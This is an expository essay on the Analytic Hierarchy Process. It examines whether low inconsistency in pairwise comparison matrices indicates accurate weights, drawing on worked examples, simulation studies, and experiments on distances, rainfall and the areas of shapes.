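Suppose the true weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1. The correct answers are then 2 for A against B, 2 for B against C, and 4 for A against C. The last two columns of the table split each expert's total squared log error between the shift and the cycles, in units of (ln 2)².

| Expert | A:B | B:C | A:C | CR | Weights | Shift | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
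| Exact | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0 | 3 |
| Cautious | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6 | 0 |
| One slip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.49, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The erratic expert gets every answer wrong by a factor of two and has a CR more than four times the usual limit, but the weights are exactly right because each row contains one overstatement and one understatement of the same size, which cancel. The cautious expert takes the square root of every true ratio. The resulting answers are perfectly consistent, but A's weight comes out at twice C's instead of four times. The indifferent expert cannot tell the objects apart and is also perfectly consistent. An analyst who applied the 0.10 rule would discard the erratic expert, the only one with the right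 weights, and keep the other three.

The same arithmetic explains why a further mistake improved the weights in Grzybowski's matrix. Before that mistake, the mean log error was −0.15 in the second object's row and +0.30 in the third's. The expert then overrated the second object against the third, which changed these means to +0.03 and +0.13. The new mistake happened to counteract the existing shift, so the weights improved even though the cycles grew and raised Saaty's index.

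These examples rely on errors that cancel or line up exactly, which real errors seldom do. The expert with one slip is more typical, because a single wrong answer always contributes to both the shift and the cycles. If the expert compares every pair of n objects, a fraction 2/n of the squared error goes into the shift and the rest into the cycles. The shift's share is two thirds for three objects, half for four and 29% for seven.

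### What contradictions reveal if errors are random

The shift and the cycles are separate quantities, so the analyst cannot infer one from the other without some assumption about where errors come from. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance σ². The n(n − 1)/2 answers can contain n − 1 independent shifts, which determine the weights, and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent cycles, one for each answer beyond the n − 1 needed to set the weights. Because the errors favour no direction, the squared error in each independent shift and each independent cycle is σ² on average. The analyst can therefore estimate σ² from the cycles and infer how large the shift is likely to be, even though they cannot observe it directly.

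Williams and Crawford's measure of consistency does the first half of this. It is the residual variance,

s² = Σ r_ij² / [(n − 1)(n − 2)/2]

which adds up the squared remainders over all pairs and divides by the number of surplus answers. It is an unbiased estimate of σ². Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez (2003), in *The geometric consistency index*, gave it the name in their title and derived limits for it that correspond to Saaty's limits for the CR.

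The variance of a log ratio of two weights is 2σ²/n. This follows from writing out m_i − m_j, the difference between the two row means. The direct comparison of i with j appears in both rows with opposite signs, so its error counts double and contributes 4σ². Each of the other n − 2 objects is compared once with i and once with j, and the errors in those two answers contribute 2σ². The total is 2nσ², and dividing it by n² gives 2σ²/n.

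In the four-object matrix with the wrong answer on A against D, the log error of that answer is ln(2/8) = −1.39. Half of its square goes into the cycles, so Σ r_ij² is 0.96, and with three surplus answers s² is about 0.32. The analyst can compute s² without knowing the true ratios, and here it equals the mean squared error of the six answers. The match is exact whenever a single answer is wrong, but in general it holds only on average. One standard error of a log ratio is √(2 × 0.32/4) = 0.40, or a factor of about 1.5. The true errors are in line with this. The geometric-mean weights make A four times D instead of eight times, an error of 1.7 standard errors, and A 1.41 times B instead of twice, an error of 0.9 standard errors.

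*Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* converts such standard errors into probabilities that two objects are in the right order, using Student's t distribution to allow for the small number of surplus answers. The four-object matrix passes the 0.10 rule, with a CR of 0.092, but this calculation gives a 23% chance that its top two objects are in the wrong order and B really outweighs A. It also gives a 9% chance that C outweighs B and a 2% chance that D outweighs A.

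The same approach gives the size of error that the 0.10 limit on the CR allows. For small errors, the CI is approximately Σ r_ij² / [n(n − 1)], so each CR value corresponds to a residual variance and therefore to a standard error.

| Objects | Surplus answers | s² at CR = 0.10 | One standard error of a ratio of weights | Factor that covers the true ratio 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.6 | over 400 |
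| 4 | 3 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

If errors are random, the residual variance at the CR limit of 0.10 is nearly the same for three objects as for seven, and a typical answer is off by a factor of about 1.8. The estimate is much less reliable with three objects, however, because it rests on a single surplus answer. In about a quarter of cases, s² comes out by chance at less than a tenth of the true variance. This explains the absurd factor of over 400, and it means that a good score on three objects is very weak evidence of the size of the expert's errors. With seven objects, such a large underestimate is extremely unlikely.

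According to Williams and Crawford, Saaty showed that for small errors, twice the CI estimates the variance of the errors. But the approximation for the CI implies that 2 × CI is about s² × (n − 2)/n, which is too low because the analyst has already fitted the weights to the same answers. With four objects, the estimate is about half of s² (0.17 rather than 0.32 for the example matrix), and with ten it is about four-fifths.

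Data can only partly show whether real errors fit the model. Laininen and Hämäläinen (2003), in *Analyzing AHP-matrices by Regression*, found that for many AHP matrices from the literature, a normal distribution with constant variance describes the log answers well enough. They give formulas for the standard deviations of the weights under this distribution. Their finding supports the half of the assumption about the cycles. Nobody can observe the row means of the errors without knowing the true weights, so the fit would look equally good if every expert had also misjudged the objects systematically.

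The assumption of equal variance can fail visibly. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) fitted the same model to answers from six researchers who had judged the relative value of fifteen works, ranging from Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory to a wiki stub. He measured each researcher's inconsistency by the estimated σ. For five of them, σ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. For the sixth, σ was 2.22, a factor of about nine. When Moss removed four of the sixth researcher's 36 answers, σ fell to about 0.87, within the others' range.

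So a high index may come from a few wild answers rather than general carelessness. Such answers can also distort the weights, because least squares gives outliers a lot of influence. Moss recommends robust regression, which limits that influence, as do Laininen and Hämäläinen. Before the removal, the sixth researcher's 95% interval for the value of Shannon's paper, relative to a reference paper, ran from about 135 to 150,000.

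### Errors that belong to objects

An expert's answers are consistent exactly when the error in every comparison of objects i and j has the form m_i − m_j, that is, when the expert behaves as if each object had a definite but wrong weight. Such errors belong to the objects and not to the individual comparisons, and no inconsistency index can detect them, however large they are.

A compressed sense of ratios is one such mechanism. If an expert's answers are the true ratios raised to some power k, the error in comparing i with j is (k − 1)(u_i − u_j), the difference between a term for i and a term for j. The cautious expert has k = ½ and the indifferent expert has k = 0. An expert with k = 2 exaggerates the ratios but is also perfectly consistent, and would give A, B and C weights of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

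A false belief about one object has the same effect. An expert who thinks B is worth twice its true value will overrate it by a factor of two in every comparison. The answers will be consistent with one another, but B's weight relative to the other objects will be twice what it should be.

An expert may also take every answer from a single remembered ranking or set of figures, such as an old league table. Twenty-one answers about seven objects then rest on only seven remembered values. The answers will be consistent whether or not the table was ever correct, and asking about more pairs adds no information.

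In practice an expert probably makes both kinds of error. Suppose that the expert's private idea of each log weight is off by an independent random amount with variance τ², and that each answer then adds a random slip with variance σ². The variance of the log ratio of two weights is

2τ² + 2σ²/n

The residual variance estimates σ² and does not include τ². With seven objects and both standard deviations equal to 0.3, the analyst would calculate a standard error of 0.16, a factor of 1.17, when the correct figure is 0.45, a factor of 1.57. More comparisons reduce the contribution of σ² but not that of τ². Moss's model for a group of raters has the same two layers, a noisy private valuation for each rater and noisy reports of it. It can estimate the first layer only because different raters' valuations can be compared, and it still could not detect an error that all the raters share.

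Independence also depends on how the expert answers, and trying to be consistent can destroy it. Moss advises against calculating later answers from remembered ones, because this makes the ratings depend on the order of the questions. Suppose an expert compares A, B and C, whose true weights are 4:2:1. The expert wrongly answers 4 for A against B, then correctly answers 2 for B against C. An expert who calculates A against C from these answers says 8 and is perfectly consistent, with weights of 8:2:1. An expert who considers A and C afresh and correctly says 4 has a CR of 0.05 and weights of 5.0:1.6:1. The independent, correct answer introduces the inconsistency, but it also brings A's weight relative to C's much closer to the true 4:1.

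Information from outside the matrix can expose some errors that belong to objects. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* covers the case where the analyst already knows the weights of some objects and the expert compares the others with them. Suppose the analyst knows that A's weight is 4 and C's is 1, and asks the cautious expert only about B. The expert says that A is 1.41 times B, which puts B at 2.83, and that B is 1.41 times C, which puts B at 1.41. These estimates differ by a factor of two, and this contradiction exposes the compression. The method takes their geometric mean, 2, which is the correct value. The indifferent expert's answers would put B at 4 and at 1, which is a larger contradiction, but their geometric mean is also 2.

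Reference values do not correct a false belief about B itself. An expert who thinks B is worth 4 says that it equals A and is four times C. Both answers put B at 4, so they do not contradict each other. The correction in the cautious expert's case is exact partly by luck, because B lies midway between A and C on a logarithmic scale. If the only reference objects were heavier than B, a compressing expert would always place B too high.

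### Contradictions forced by the answer scale

An accurate expert can also look inconsistent, because the scale may not contain the true answer. If A is five times B and B is three times C, then A is 15 times C, but the highest value on the scale is 9. The answers 5, 3 and 9 give a CR of 0.025 and weights of 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, compared with true weights of 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05. If both ratios are 5, A is 25 times C, and the closest available answers, 5, 5 and 9, have a CR of 0.101. An expert who knows the objects perfectly would therefore fail the 0.10 rule.

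The scale's upper bound causes a systematic error, since it can only pull answers toward equality. In the three-object case, one third of the squared error appears as a contradiction and two thirds as a shift in the weights. This contradiction comes from answering each question as accurately as the scale allows. The expert could avoid it by answering 3, 3 and 9, but the resulting weights of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 would be further from the truth for all three objects.

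The gaps between the steps of the scale also cause errors, though usually smaller ones. Grzybowski rounds the exact ratios of four objects with weights of 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10 to the nearest values on Saaty's scale, giving 2, 2 and 5 for the first object against the others, 1 and 3 for the second against the third and fourth, and 2 for the third against the fourth. These answers are slightly inconsistent, with a CR of about 0.006, and the geometric-mean weights are wrong by about 7% on average. The weights from his other error-free expert, whose rounded matrix was perfectly consistent, were wrong by 11% on average. Rounding alone can therefore make the more accurate of two matrices the less consistent one.

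Replacing the scale changes these problems without removing them. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that an upper bound and discrete steps have undesirable effects on any ratio scale, not just Saaty's. Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana, who study how the most common AHP scales perform, build on earlier findings that preferences derived from ratio judgements are sensitive to the scale. Other researchers design scales to improve consistency, including Vommi and Vommi (2025) in *A Novel Scale for Inconsistency Reduction in the Pair-Wise Comparison Matrices*.

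Lower inconsistency is a poor reason to choose a scale, because compressing the numbers reduces inconsistency by itself. If an analyst replaces every value on Saaty's scale with its square root, the erratic expert's answers of 4, 4 and 2 become 2, 2 and 1.41. The CR falls from 0.43 to about 0.10 if the analyst keeps the old random index, but most of that improvement disappears if the analyst recalculates the index for the new scale. The weights were exactly right before the change, but become 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, the same as the cautious expert's.

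## Simulations of how error grows with inconsistency

A researcher who simulates an expert can compute both the inconsistency index and the error in the weights, because the researcher chooses the true weights. Most simulations follow the same steps:

1. Draw true weights at random and fill a consistent matrix with their ratios.
2. Multiply each answer above the diagonal by its own random factor, often between 0.5 and 1.5, which stands for the expert's error.
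3. Round the answers to Saaty's scale and put their reciprocals below the diagonal.
4. Derive weights from the disturbed matrix, and record both its inconsistency index and the distance between the derived and the true weights.

After thousands of repetitions, the researcher can see how large the error tends to be at each value of the index.

Researchers have disagreed about which probability distribution the random factors should come from. Starczewski (2016), in *Relationship between priority ratios disturbances and priority estimation errors*, tried four families of distributions with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. He measured relative error, the average error of the weights as a share of their true values. With five objects, the median relative error across the four families was between 6.7% and 7.3% at a standard deviation of 0.1, and between 9.3% and 10.1% at 0.2. He concluded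 that the size of the errors matters but the shape of their distribution hardly does. However, he drew every factor independently, so his result does not cover errors that follow a pattern.

A simulation's results also depend on how it defines accuracy. Herman and Koczkodaj (2018), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Pairwise Comparison*, introduced errors into a million matrices for each combination of four matrix sizes and five error sizes. Their "accuracy" is the distance between the expert's answers and the ratios of the derived weights. It worsens as the inconsistency index rises, but this is almost inevitable, since both numbers measure how badly the answers fit together. Herman and Koczkodaj call the inference from low inconsistency to weights near the true values "purely speculative". The 0.10 rule is also lenient with errors of this kind, since the average CR was only about 0.025 when answers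 were off by up to 50%.

### Which index predicts the error best

Grzybowski distinguishes three things that people call inconsistency. The first is how far the matrix is from a consistent one. The second is how trustworthy the judge is, which depends on the number and size of the judge's errors. The third is how useful the matrix is for estimating the weights. For geometric-mean weights, these correspond to the cycles, the total error and the shift. Users of the AHP mostly care about the third, and he tested how well four indices predict it: Saaty's CI, the geometric consistency index, Koczkodaj's index, and a new index that averages Koczkodaj's measure over all triads instead of taking the worst.

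In his first simulation, one answer was wrong and its error grew in 25 steps. Every index rose with the error in the weights at each step. This follows from arithmetic, because the squared error of a single wrong answer always splits between shift and cycles in the same proportions.

In his second simulation, Grzybowski picked one factor between 1.1 and 1.8 and applied it to one answer after another until all the answers were wrong. The table gives the average rank correlation between each index and the relative error of the geometric-mean weights. A value of 1 means the two always rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

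| Objects | Saaty's CI | Geometric consistency index | Koczkodaj's index | Average over triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.09 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −0.04 | 0.68 |

The correlations are weak because the errors have a common direction. Every factor is above 1 and applies to an answer above the diagonal, so every error favours the object that comes earlier in the list. With four objects, the squared log error divides as follows, averaged over all the orders in which the six mistakes can occur (in units of the squared logarithm of the factor):

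| Wrong answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.90 | 2.80 | 3.83 | 5.00 |
| Cycles | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

After the fourth mistake, each further mistake makes the weights less accurate on average but the matrix more consistent. Koczkodaj's index does worst because it has the same value when all six answers are wrong as when only one is.

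Grzybowski regards his third simulation as the most realistic. He gave every answer a small random error, and in three quarters of the runs he also gave one answer a large error, a factor between 2 and 4. He rounded the answers to Saaty's scale, made 240,000 matrices with four objects, and sorted them into fifteen classes by the value of the index. The table shows five of the classes for Saaty's CI, which I converted to the CR. The error is the average absolute difference between the eigenvector weights and the true weights.

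| Average CR in the class | 10% of errors are below | Median error | 90% of errors are below | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| 0.33 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.039 |

The mean error roughly doubled as the CR rose from zero to 0.05, then levelled off. The 0.10 limit lies on the flat part, so the weights from matrices far above the limit were about as accurate as those from matrices just below it. Errors also varied widely within each class. About one in ten of the most consistent matrices had an error as large as that of a typical matrix at the limit.

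With the new index, the mean error rose from each class to the next, from 0.019 to 0.042, which gives a perfect rank correlation. This correlation is between the averages of fifteen classes, not between individual matrices. The last five averages range only from 0.040 to 0.042, so the new index separates the worse classes hardly better than the CI does. Koczkodaj's index did well with four objects but was the worst of the four indices with more than five. With more than seven objects, the differences between the indices almost disappeared.

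Grzybowski proposes an acceptance rule based on his new index. For each range of the index, his tables list the errors that 10%, 50% and 90% of the simulated matrices stay below. Users then decide whether it would be worse to reject a good matrix or accept a bad one, as in a statistical test. A user who mainly wants to avoid accepting a bad matrix checks the 90% figure and rejects the matrix if that figure is too high.

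In the matrix with the wrong answer on A against D, two triads score 0.75 and two score 0, so the new index is 0.375. Of the simulated matrices with about this value, half had a relative error below about 18%, and nine in ten had one below about 33%. The geometric-mean weights of this matrix have a relative error of 28%. A user who could tolerate an error of a third would accept the matrix, but one who needed an error below 20% would not.

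### Error bands

Kazibudzki (2017), in *The quality of priority ratios estimation*, used nearly the same design, but with a large error in every matrix. He criticises the usual random factors as lopsided. For example, a factor drawn from between 0.01 and 1.99 can divide an answer by 100 but can't quite double it. He used a more symmetric distribution to compare methods of deriving weights, but in his study of inconsistency he still drew the factors for small errors from between 0.5 and 1.5.

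Six existing indices failed to rise steadily with the error, so he proposed another. It takes the squared logarithm of each triad's contradiction, averages these over the triads, and divides the average by one plus the largest of them. He then computed the range of errors at each level of the index, from 10,000 matrices with four objects and geometric-mean weights:

| Kazibudzki's index | 5% of errors are below | Mean error | 95% of errors are below |
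|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| 0.200 to 0.227 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 0.307 to 0.333 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.121 |
| 0.440 and above | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.145 |

The mean error almost triples from the first row to the last, but the bands mostly overlap. One in twenty of the most consistent matrices had a larger error than the average matrix in the least consistent class.

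Kazibudzki uses these bands to judge whether the order of the objects is reliable. He argues that at an index of about 0.32, weights of 0.345, 0.335 and 0.32 could belong in almost any order, whereas weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 allow confidence in the order. The first claim is right, but the second does not follow, because the band limits only the average error over all the weights. Moving 0.125 from the weight of 0.6 to the weight of 0.35 would make them equal, with an average error of only 0.083 over the three weights, well below the limit of 0.121.

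In a later paper, *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices*, Kazibudzki (2022) calls the assumption that more consistent judgements give better weights "purely heuristic" and adds that it does not hold entirely for every known index. He tested it with another index and found that the mean absolute error rose steadily from 0.018 in the most consistent class to 0.068 in the least consistent.

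Part of this rise may come from matrix size, because he pooled matrices of four to nine objects. The average weight is 0.25 with four objects and 0.11 with nine, so absolute errors are smaller in large matrices. In the 2017 study, the most consistent matrices had a mean error of 0.025 with four objects and 0.007 with nine. If large matrices also tend to score lower on the new index, size alone would produce some of the link.

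Among matrices with three to six objects, one in ten in the most consistent class had a relative error above 58%, compared with 49% in the next class. This is probably because Saaty's scale stops at 9. Suppose the true weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The closest available answers are 9, 9 and 1, which are perfectly consistent but give the two small objects weights of 0.09, nine times their true value. Starczewski suspects the same cause for the extreme errors in his simulation, where one matrix had an average relative error of more than 12,000% even though the random factors had a standard deviation of only 0.1.

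### Limits derived from a tolerated error

Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024), in *Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates*, derive the minimum acceptable consistency from the error that the user can tolerate. Their index is 1 for a consistent matrix and falls as contradictions grow. It uses spanning trees, which are sets of n − 1 comparisons that link all n objects. Five objects have 125 spanning trees, and each tree gives an estimate of every object's weight. The index is the level of agreement among these estimates for the object where they agree least.

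The simulations used five objects with true weights in the proportions 1, 1.73, 3, 5.20 and 9, and made every answer too high or too low by a fixed percentage δ. A genetic algorithm, which searches by recombining the best candidates found so far, looked for the pattern of errors that moved the calculated weights furthest from the true ones. A second search looked for the pattern with the lowest consistency index. Both searches were repeated for values of δ up to 50%, and their results were paired at each value.

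| Tolerated deviation of a weight | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable index | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

This limit improves on the 0.10 rule by depending on how accurate the result has to be, but the searches do not support it. They show that if no answer is off by more than δ, the weights deviate by at most a certain amount and the index is at least a certain value. The user needs the converse, that if the index is at least that value, the weights deviate by at most that amount.

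An index below the limit means that some answer is off by more than δ, but an index above it can occur with errors of any size. Suppose an expert overrates the least important of the five objects by half in all four of its comparisons and gets everything else right. The matrix is perfectly consistent, so its index is 1 and passes even the strictest limit, which is for deviations below 10%, yet that object's weight is 46% too high.

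The two searches also favor opposite patterns of error. Suppose that the weights are geometric means and every answer is too high or too low by the same factor f. The total squared log error is then the same for every pattern and is split between the cycles and the shift in the weights, so the least consistent patterns have the most accurate weights. With three objects there are eight patterns. In two of them, the direct and indirect estimates differ by a factor of f³ and the weights are exactly right. In the other six, the estimates differ only by a factor of f, but the weights are wrong.

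With five objects, the errors can overrate each object against two others and underrate it against the remaining two, which makes the contradictions as large as possible and again leaves the weights exactly right. This opposition between inconsistency and error in the weights is only approximate in the simulation by Tsyganok and colleagues, because raising and lowering an answer by the same percentage are not equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and their index is not a sum of squares. But their method, which averages the weights from all the spanning trees, is close to the geometric-mean method, and identical to it if the average is geometric. Their table therefore probably pairs the worst weights from one matrix with the worst consistency from a very different one.

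Searching for the largest deviation is sound for other purposes. *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses such a search to measure how stable a method is when experts make errors, and this measurement doesn't require inferring anything from consistency.

Starczewski and Grzybowski (2020), in *New look at the inconsistency analysis in the pairwise-comparisons-based prioritization problems*, avoid the problem by pairing each simulated matrix's index with its outcome. They fit a regression that gives the probability of a wrong ranking at each value of an index, and users accept a matrix if they find that risk acceptable. This gives users the probability they need, provided that the expert makes errors like the simulated ones.

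### How far the simulated errors build in the link

Independent errors usually produce contradictions, but an inconsistency index does not necessarily indicate accuracy. Suppose every simulated expert made independent errors whose logarithms were normally distributed with the same variance. The part of the error that shifts the geometric-mean weights would then be statistically independent of the part that creates contradictions, because the two parts are perpendicular and the error is equally likely to point in any direction. Apart from the effects of rounding, the index would not help identify which matrices had the more accurate weights.

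Inconsistency is linked to worse weights when experts differ in how large their errors are. A high index is then evidence of a careless expert, whose weights tend to be worse. Single large errors also create a link, since each one adds to both the shift and the cycles. Grzybowski's third simulation has both features, because a quarter of its matrices have no large error and the rest have one of varying size. The strength of the link therefore depends partly on how widely the researcher chooses to spread the errors.

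This may also explain why the error in that simulation stops rising. A single error by a factor of 4, the largest he allowed, gives a CI of about 0.083 with four objects, and the mean error peaks in the class of matrices with a CI between 0.072 and 0.083. Beyond that, a higher CI probably means that more of the error has gone into the cycles, not that there is more error.

None of these designs includes an expert who holds a false belief about an object. A researcher could add one by changing some of the true weights before building the matrix, then measuring the error against the original weights. Before rounding, every index would stay the same, but the weights would usually be less accurate at every level of the index. The error bands are therefore too narrow for experts with such beliefs. Of the simulations described, Grzybowski's second comes closest to this case because all its errors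 favour the objects listed earlier. With four objects, its highest rank correlation between an index and the relative error of the geometric-mean weights was 0.40.

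## Experiments in which the true answer was known

Simulated experts have only the false beliefs that researchers give them. To study how consistency relates to accuracy in real people, experimenters ask them to compare things whose values are known, such as distances, and check the resulting weights against the correct ones. Few researchers have done this and reported both the inconsistency and the error.

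### Distances from Milan

For *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2010) asked 69 economics students at an Italian university how far five cities are from Milan. For each of the ten pairs, a student named the farther city and gave a whole number from 1 to 9 for how many times farther it was. Better estimates earned more money. The true distances of Turin, Venice, Rome, Naples and Palermo are in the proportions 1 : 2.0 : 4.0 : 5.3 : 7.1, so every ratio fits on the scale. Rounding to whole numbers did little harm, since a student who knew the distances and rounded each ratio correctly would have a CR of about 0.01.

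The usual model treats an answer as the true ratio times a random factor. Bernasconi and colleagues added a systematic distortion. If z is the logarithm of the ratio of two weights, their model is

ln a_ij = z + βz³ + e_ij

When β is 0, this is the usual model. When β is negative, the respondent understates ratios, large ones most of all. They estimated β separately for each student from that student's ten answers, without using the true distances.

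For 47 of the 69 students, the 95% confidence interval ruled out undistorted answers. Most students understated the ratios, increasingly so as the ratios grew, and only four tended to overstate them. With a β of −0.08, a student would judge Venice to be 1.9 times as far away as Turin instead of the true 2.0, Rome 3.2 times instead of 4.0, and Palermo 3.9 times instead of 7.1.

This compression makes answers inconsistent, whereas taking the square root of every ratio would leave them perfectly consistent. With a β of −0.08, the direct answer for Palermo against Turin is 3.9, but the answers for Palermo against Rome and Rome against Turin multiply to 5.7. Two loudness experiments that Bernasconi and colleagues cite found the same kind of inconsistency. Listeners' "twice as loud" and "three times as loud" did not combine into "six times as loud", although the order of the two steps made no difference.

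Bernasconi and colleagues also concluded that the distortion harmed both the weights and consistency more than random error did. When they removed the estimated random errors from the matrices, the largest eigenvalue fell only slightly. Most of the contradictions disappeared only when they removed the distortion as well. If they are right, a person who systematically distorts ratios will make contradictory comparisons even without random error.

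There is reason to doubt the part about consistency. With the true distances and a β of −0.08, the CR is only about 0.005, whereas the students' average was 0.067. A β much below that would make the answers fall as the true ratio rises. Students who imagined the distances as more spread out than they are would be less consistent, but the fitted curve may also partly reflect ordinary slips. The finding that most students compress large ratios doesn't depend on this. If anything, the small CR makes that finding more worrying, because the same distortion cuts Palermo's weight from 7.1 times Turin's to 4.8 times while barely raising the CR.

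They suggest using the fitted curve to correct the weights, or warning respondents that they tend to understate large ratios. The correction needs no true values, so an analyst could use it on questions with unknown answers. But it corrects only the bend in the curve. An analyst cannot identify a respondent who takes the square root of every ratio, because that respondent gives the same answers as one who believes the distances are less spread out. Pooling respondents' answers may not help much either. Bernasconi (2014), in *Empirical properties of group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, reports that cognitive distortions disturbed group results more than random errors did.

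### Familiar and unfamiliar quantities

The same project included two more tasks, in which people compared five probabilities and five rainfall figures. Wedley (2014), in *Comparison Accuracy*, reanalysed all three tasks using 207 matrices, 69 for each task. He derived eigenvector weights from each matrix and compared the ratio of each pair of weights with the true ratio. He then measured how closely each person's CR tracked that person's error.

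| | Distance | Probability | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CR | 0.067 | 0.148 | 0.080 |
| Average absolute error of the weight ratios | 0.86 | 0.94 | 2.20 |
| Average proportional error of the weight ratios | 43% | 56% | 315% |
| Correlation between CR and absolute error | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Variation in absolute error that CR explains | 47% | 21% | 0% |

An absolute error of 0.86 means that a true ratio of 4 typically came out near 3.1 or 4.9. Reversals can easily produce proportional errors as large as those for rainfall. Suppose one place gets half as much rain as another, but a respondent's weights give it twice as much. The ratio should be 0.5 but comes out as 2, an error of 300%.

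In the distance and probability tasks, less consistent people also tended to be less accurate. If CR and error followed a normal distribution, the more consistent of two randomly chosen people would be the more accurate about 74% of the time for distances and 65% for probabilities, compared with 50% by chance, so consistency is a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy. As in the simulations, the link probably arises because some people are more careless than others. However, a few very inconsistent people may account for much of the correlation, because the standard deviation of the CR was larger than its average in all three tasks.

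The link disappeared for rainfall. The people judging it were about as consistent as those judging distances, with an average CR within the 0.10 limit, but their weights were far from the true values. Anyone who applied the limit to the averages would have accepted the rainfall weights and sent back the probability weights, whose absolute errors were less than half as large. With 69 people, the true correlation for rainfall could plausibly be as high as about 0.27, but even then the CR would explain only 7% of the variation in error.

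Random error cannot account for this. If all errors were random, an average CR of 0.067 would imply a standard error of about a factor of 1.4 in a ratio of two weights, and an average CR of 0.080 would imply almost the same. The weights should then have been about equally accurate in both tasks, yet the proportional error for rainfall was seven times larger. The natural explanation is that people had mistaken beliefs about where it rains but reported them fairly faithfully, and that the contradictions in their answers measured how faithful those reports were.

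There is weak evidence that people shared some of these wrong beliefs. For every matrix, Wedley also derived seven sets of weights, each from only four of the ten answers, and counted how often each set came closest to the truth. For rainfall, the two sets based on comparisons with the third- and fourth-smallest objects had 44 of the 72 wins and ties. For distances and probabilities, those two sets had only 12. Random errors would not explain why the same two sets did so well in one task and so badly in the others.

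Wedley concludes that a judge has to be both knowledgeable about the subject and conscientious, and that the CR is not a reliable indicator of accuracy. The second conclusion is a little too broad for his own data, in which the CR was a fair indicator for two of the three tasks. In those two tasks the CR mostly reflected conscientiousness, which helps only if the judge also has some knowledge of the subject.

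His count of the most accurate weights also bears on the value of surplus answers. The eigenvector weights, which use all ten answers, were best or tied for best in only 18 of the 207 matrices, while weights from the four comparisons with the smallest object were best in 81. Counting wins understates the accuracy of an average, which is seldom the closest estimate even when it is reliably close. But for distances, the weights from the four comparisons also had a significantly lower average error than the eigenvector weights. For probabilities, the eigenvector weights had the lowest average error, though the difference was not significant.

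If errors were independent, ten answers should have been more accurate than four. For distances they weren't, which is another sign that the errors followed a pattern. The result is still puzzling given the compression that Bernasconi and colleagues found, since comparisons with the smallest object involve the largest ratios, which people supposedly understate most. Whole-number answers may explain some of it. Naples is 1.34 times as far from Milan as Rome is, so a student must answer 1 or 2 and be wrong by 25% or 49%. Palermo is 7.1 times as far as Turin, so an answer of 7 is almost exactly right.

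### The areas of figures

In the test that defenders of the AHP like best, people compare the areas of several figures in pairs, by eye, and the analyst checks the resulting weights against the measured areas. Rozann Saaty (2007), in *Validating the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, presents examples in which knowledgeable people's comparisons came close to objective measures. She says these examples are meant to build confidence in judgements where no such measures exist.

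Expert Choice (2019) gives figures for a group of executives at the Ford Motor Company, who compared five shapes using verbal answers. The last column below shows the weights if the executives had only put the shapes in the right order and the analyst had assigned weights in the proportions 5:4:3:2:1.

| Shape | True share of the area | Weight from comparisons | Weight from rank alone |
|---|---|---|---|
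| Circle | 47.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| Square | 23.2% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Diamond | 15.1% | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| Rectangle | 9.3% | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Triangle | 4.9% | 4.8% | 6.7% |

The weights based on the comparisons were off by 1.0 percentage point on average and those based on the ranks by 5.7, so the executives' answers contained information about size as well as order. The least accurate weight, the rectangle's, was about a fifth too low. This is good evidence that people can judge ratios, and that the method can turn those judgements into accurate numbers when the judges can see what they are judging.

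It is much weaker evidence about quantities that judges cannot see. The rainfall task used the same kind of question and the same arithmetic, but the weights were very inaccurate because of what the judges knew. *Validity of the AHP/ANP* (Von Solms, 2011) lists validation examples among the arguments people give for the method's validity, along with the argument that it would not be so widely used if it did not work. Neither argument bears on the link between consistency and accuracy. Testing that link requires comparing more and less consistent judges on the same task, so a single good result for one group is not enough.

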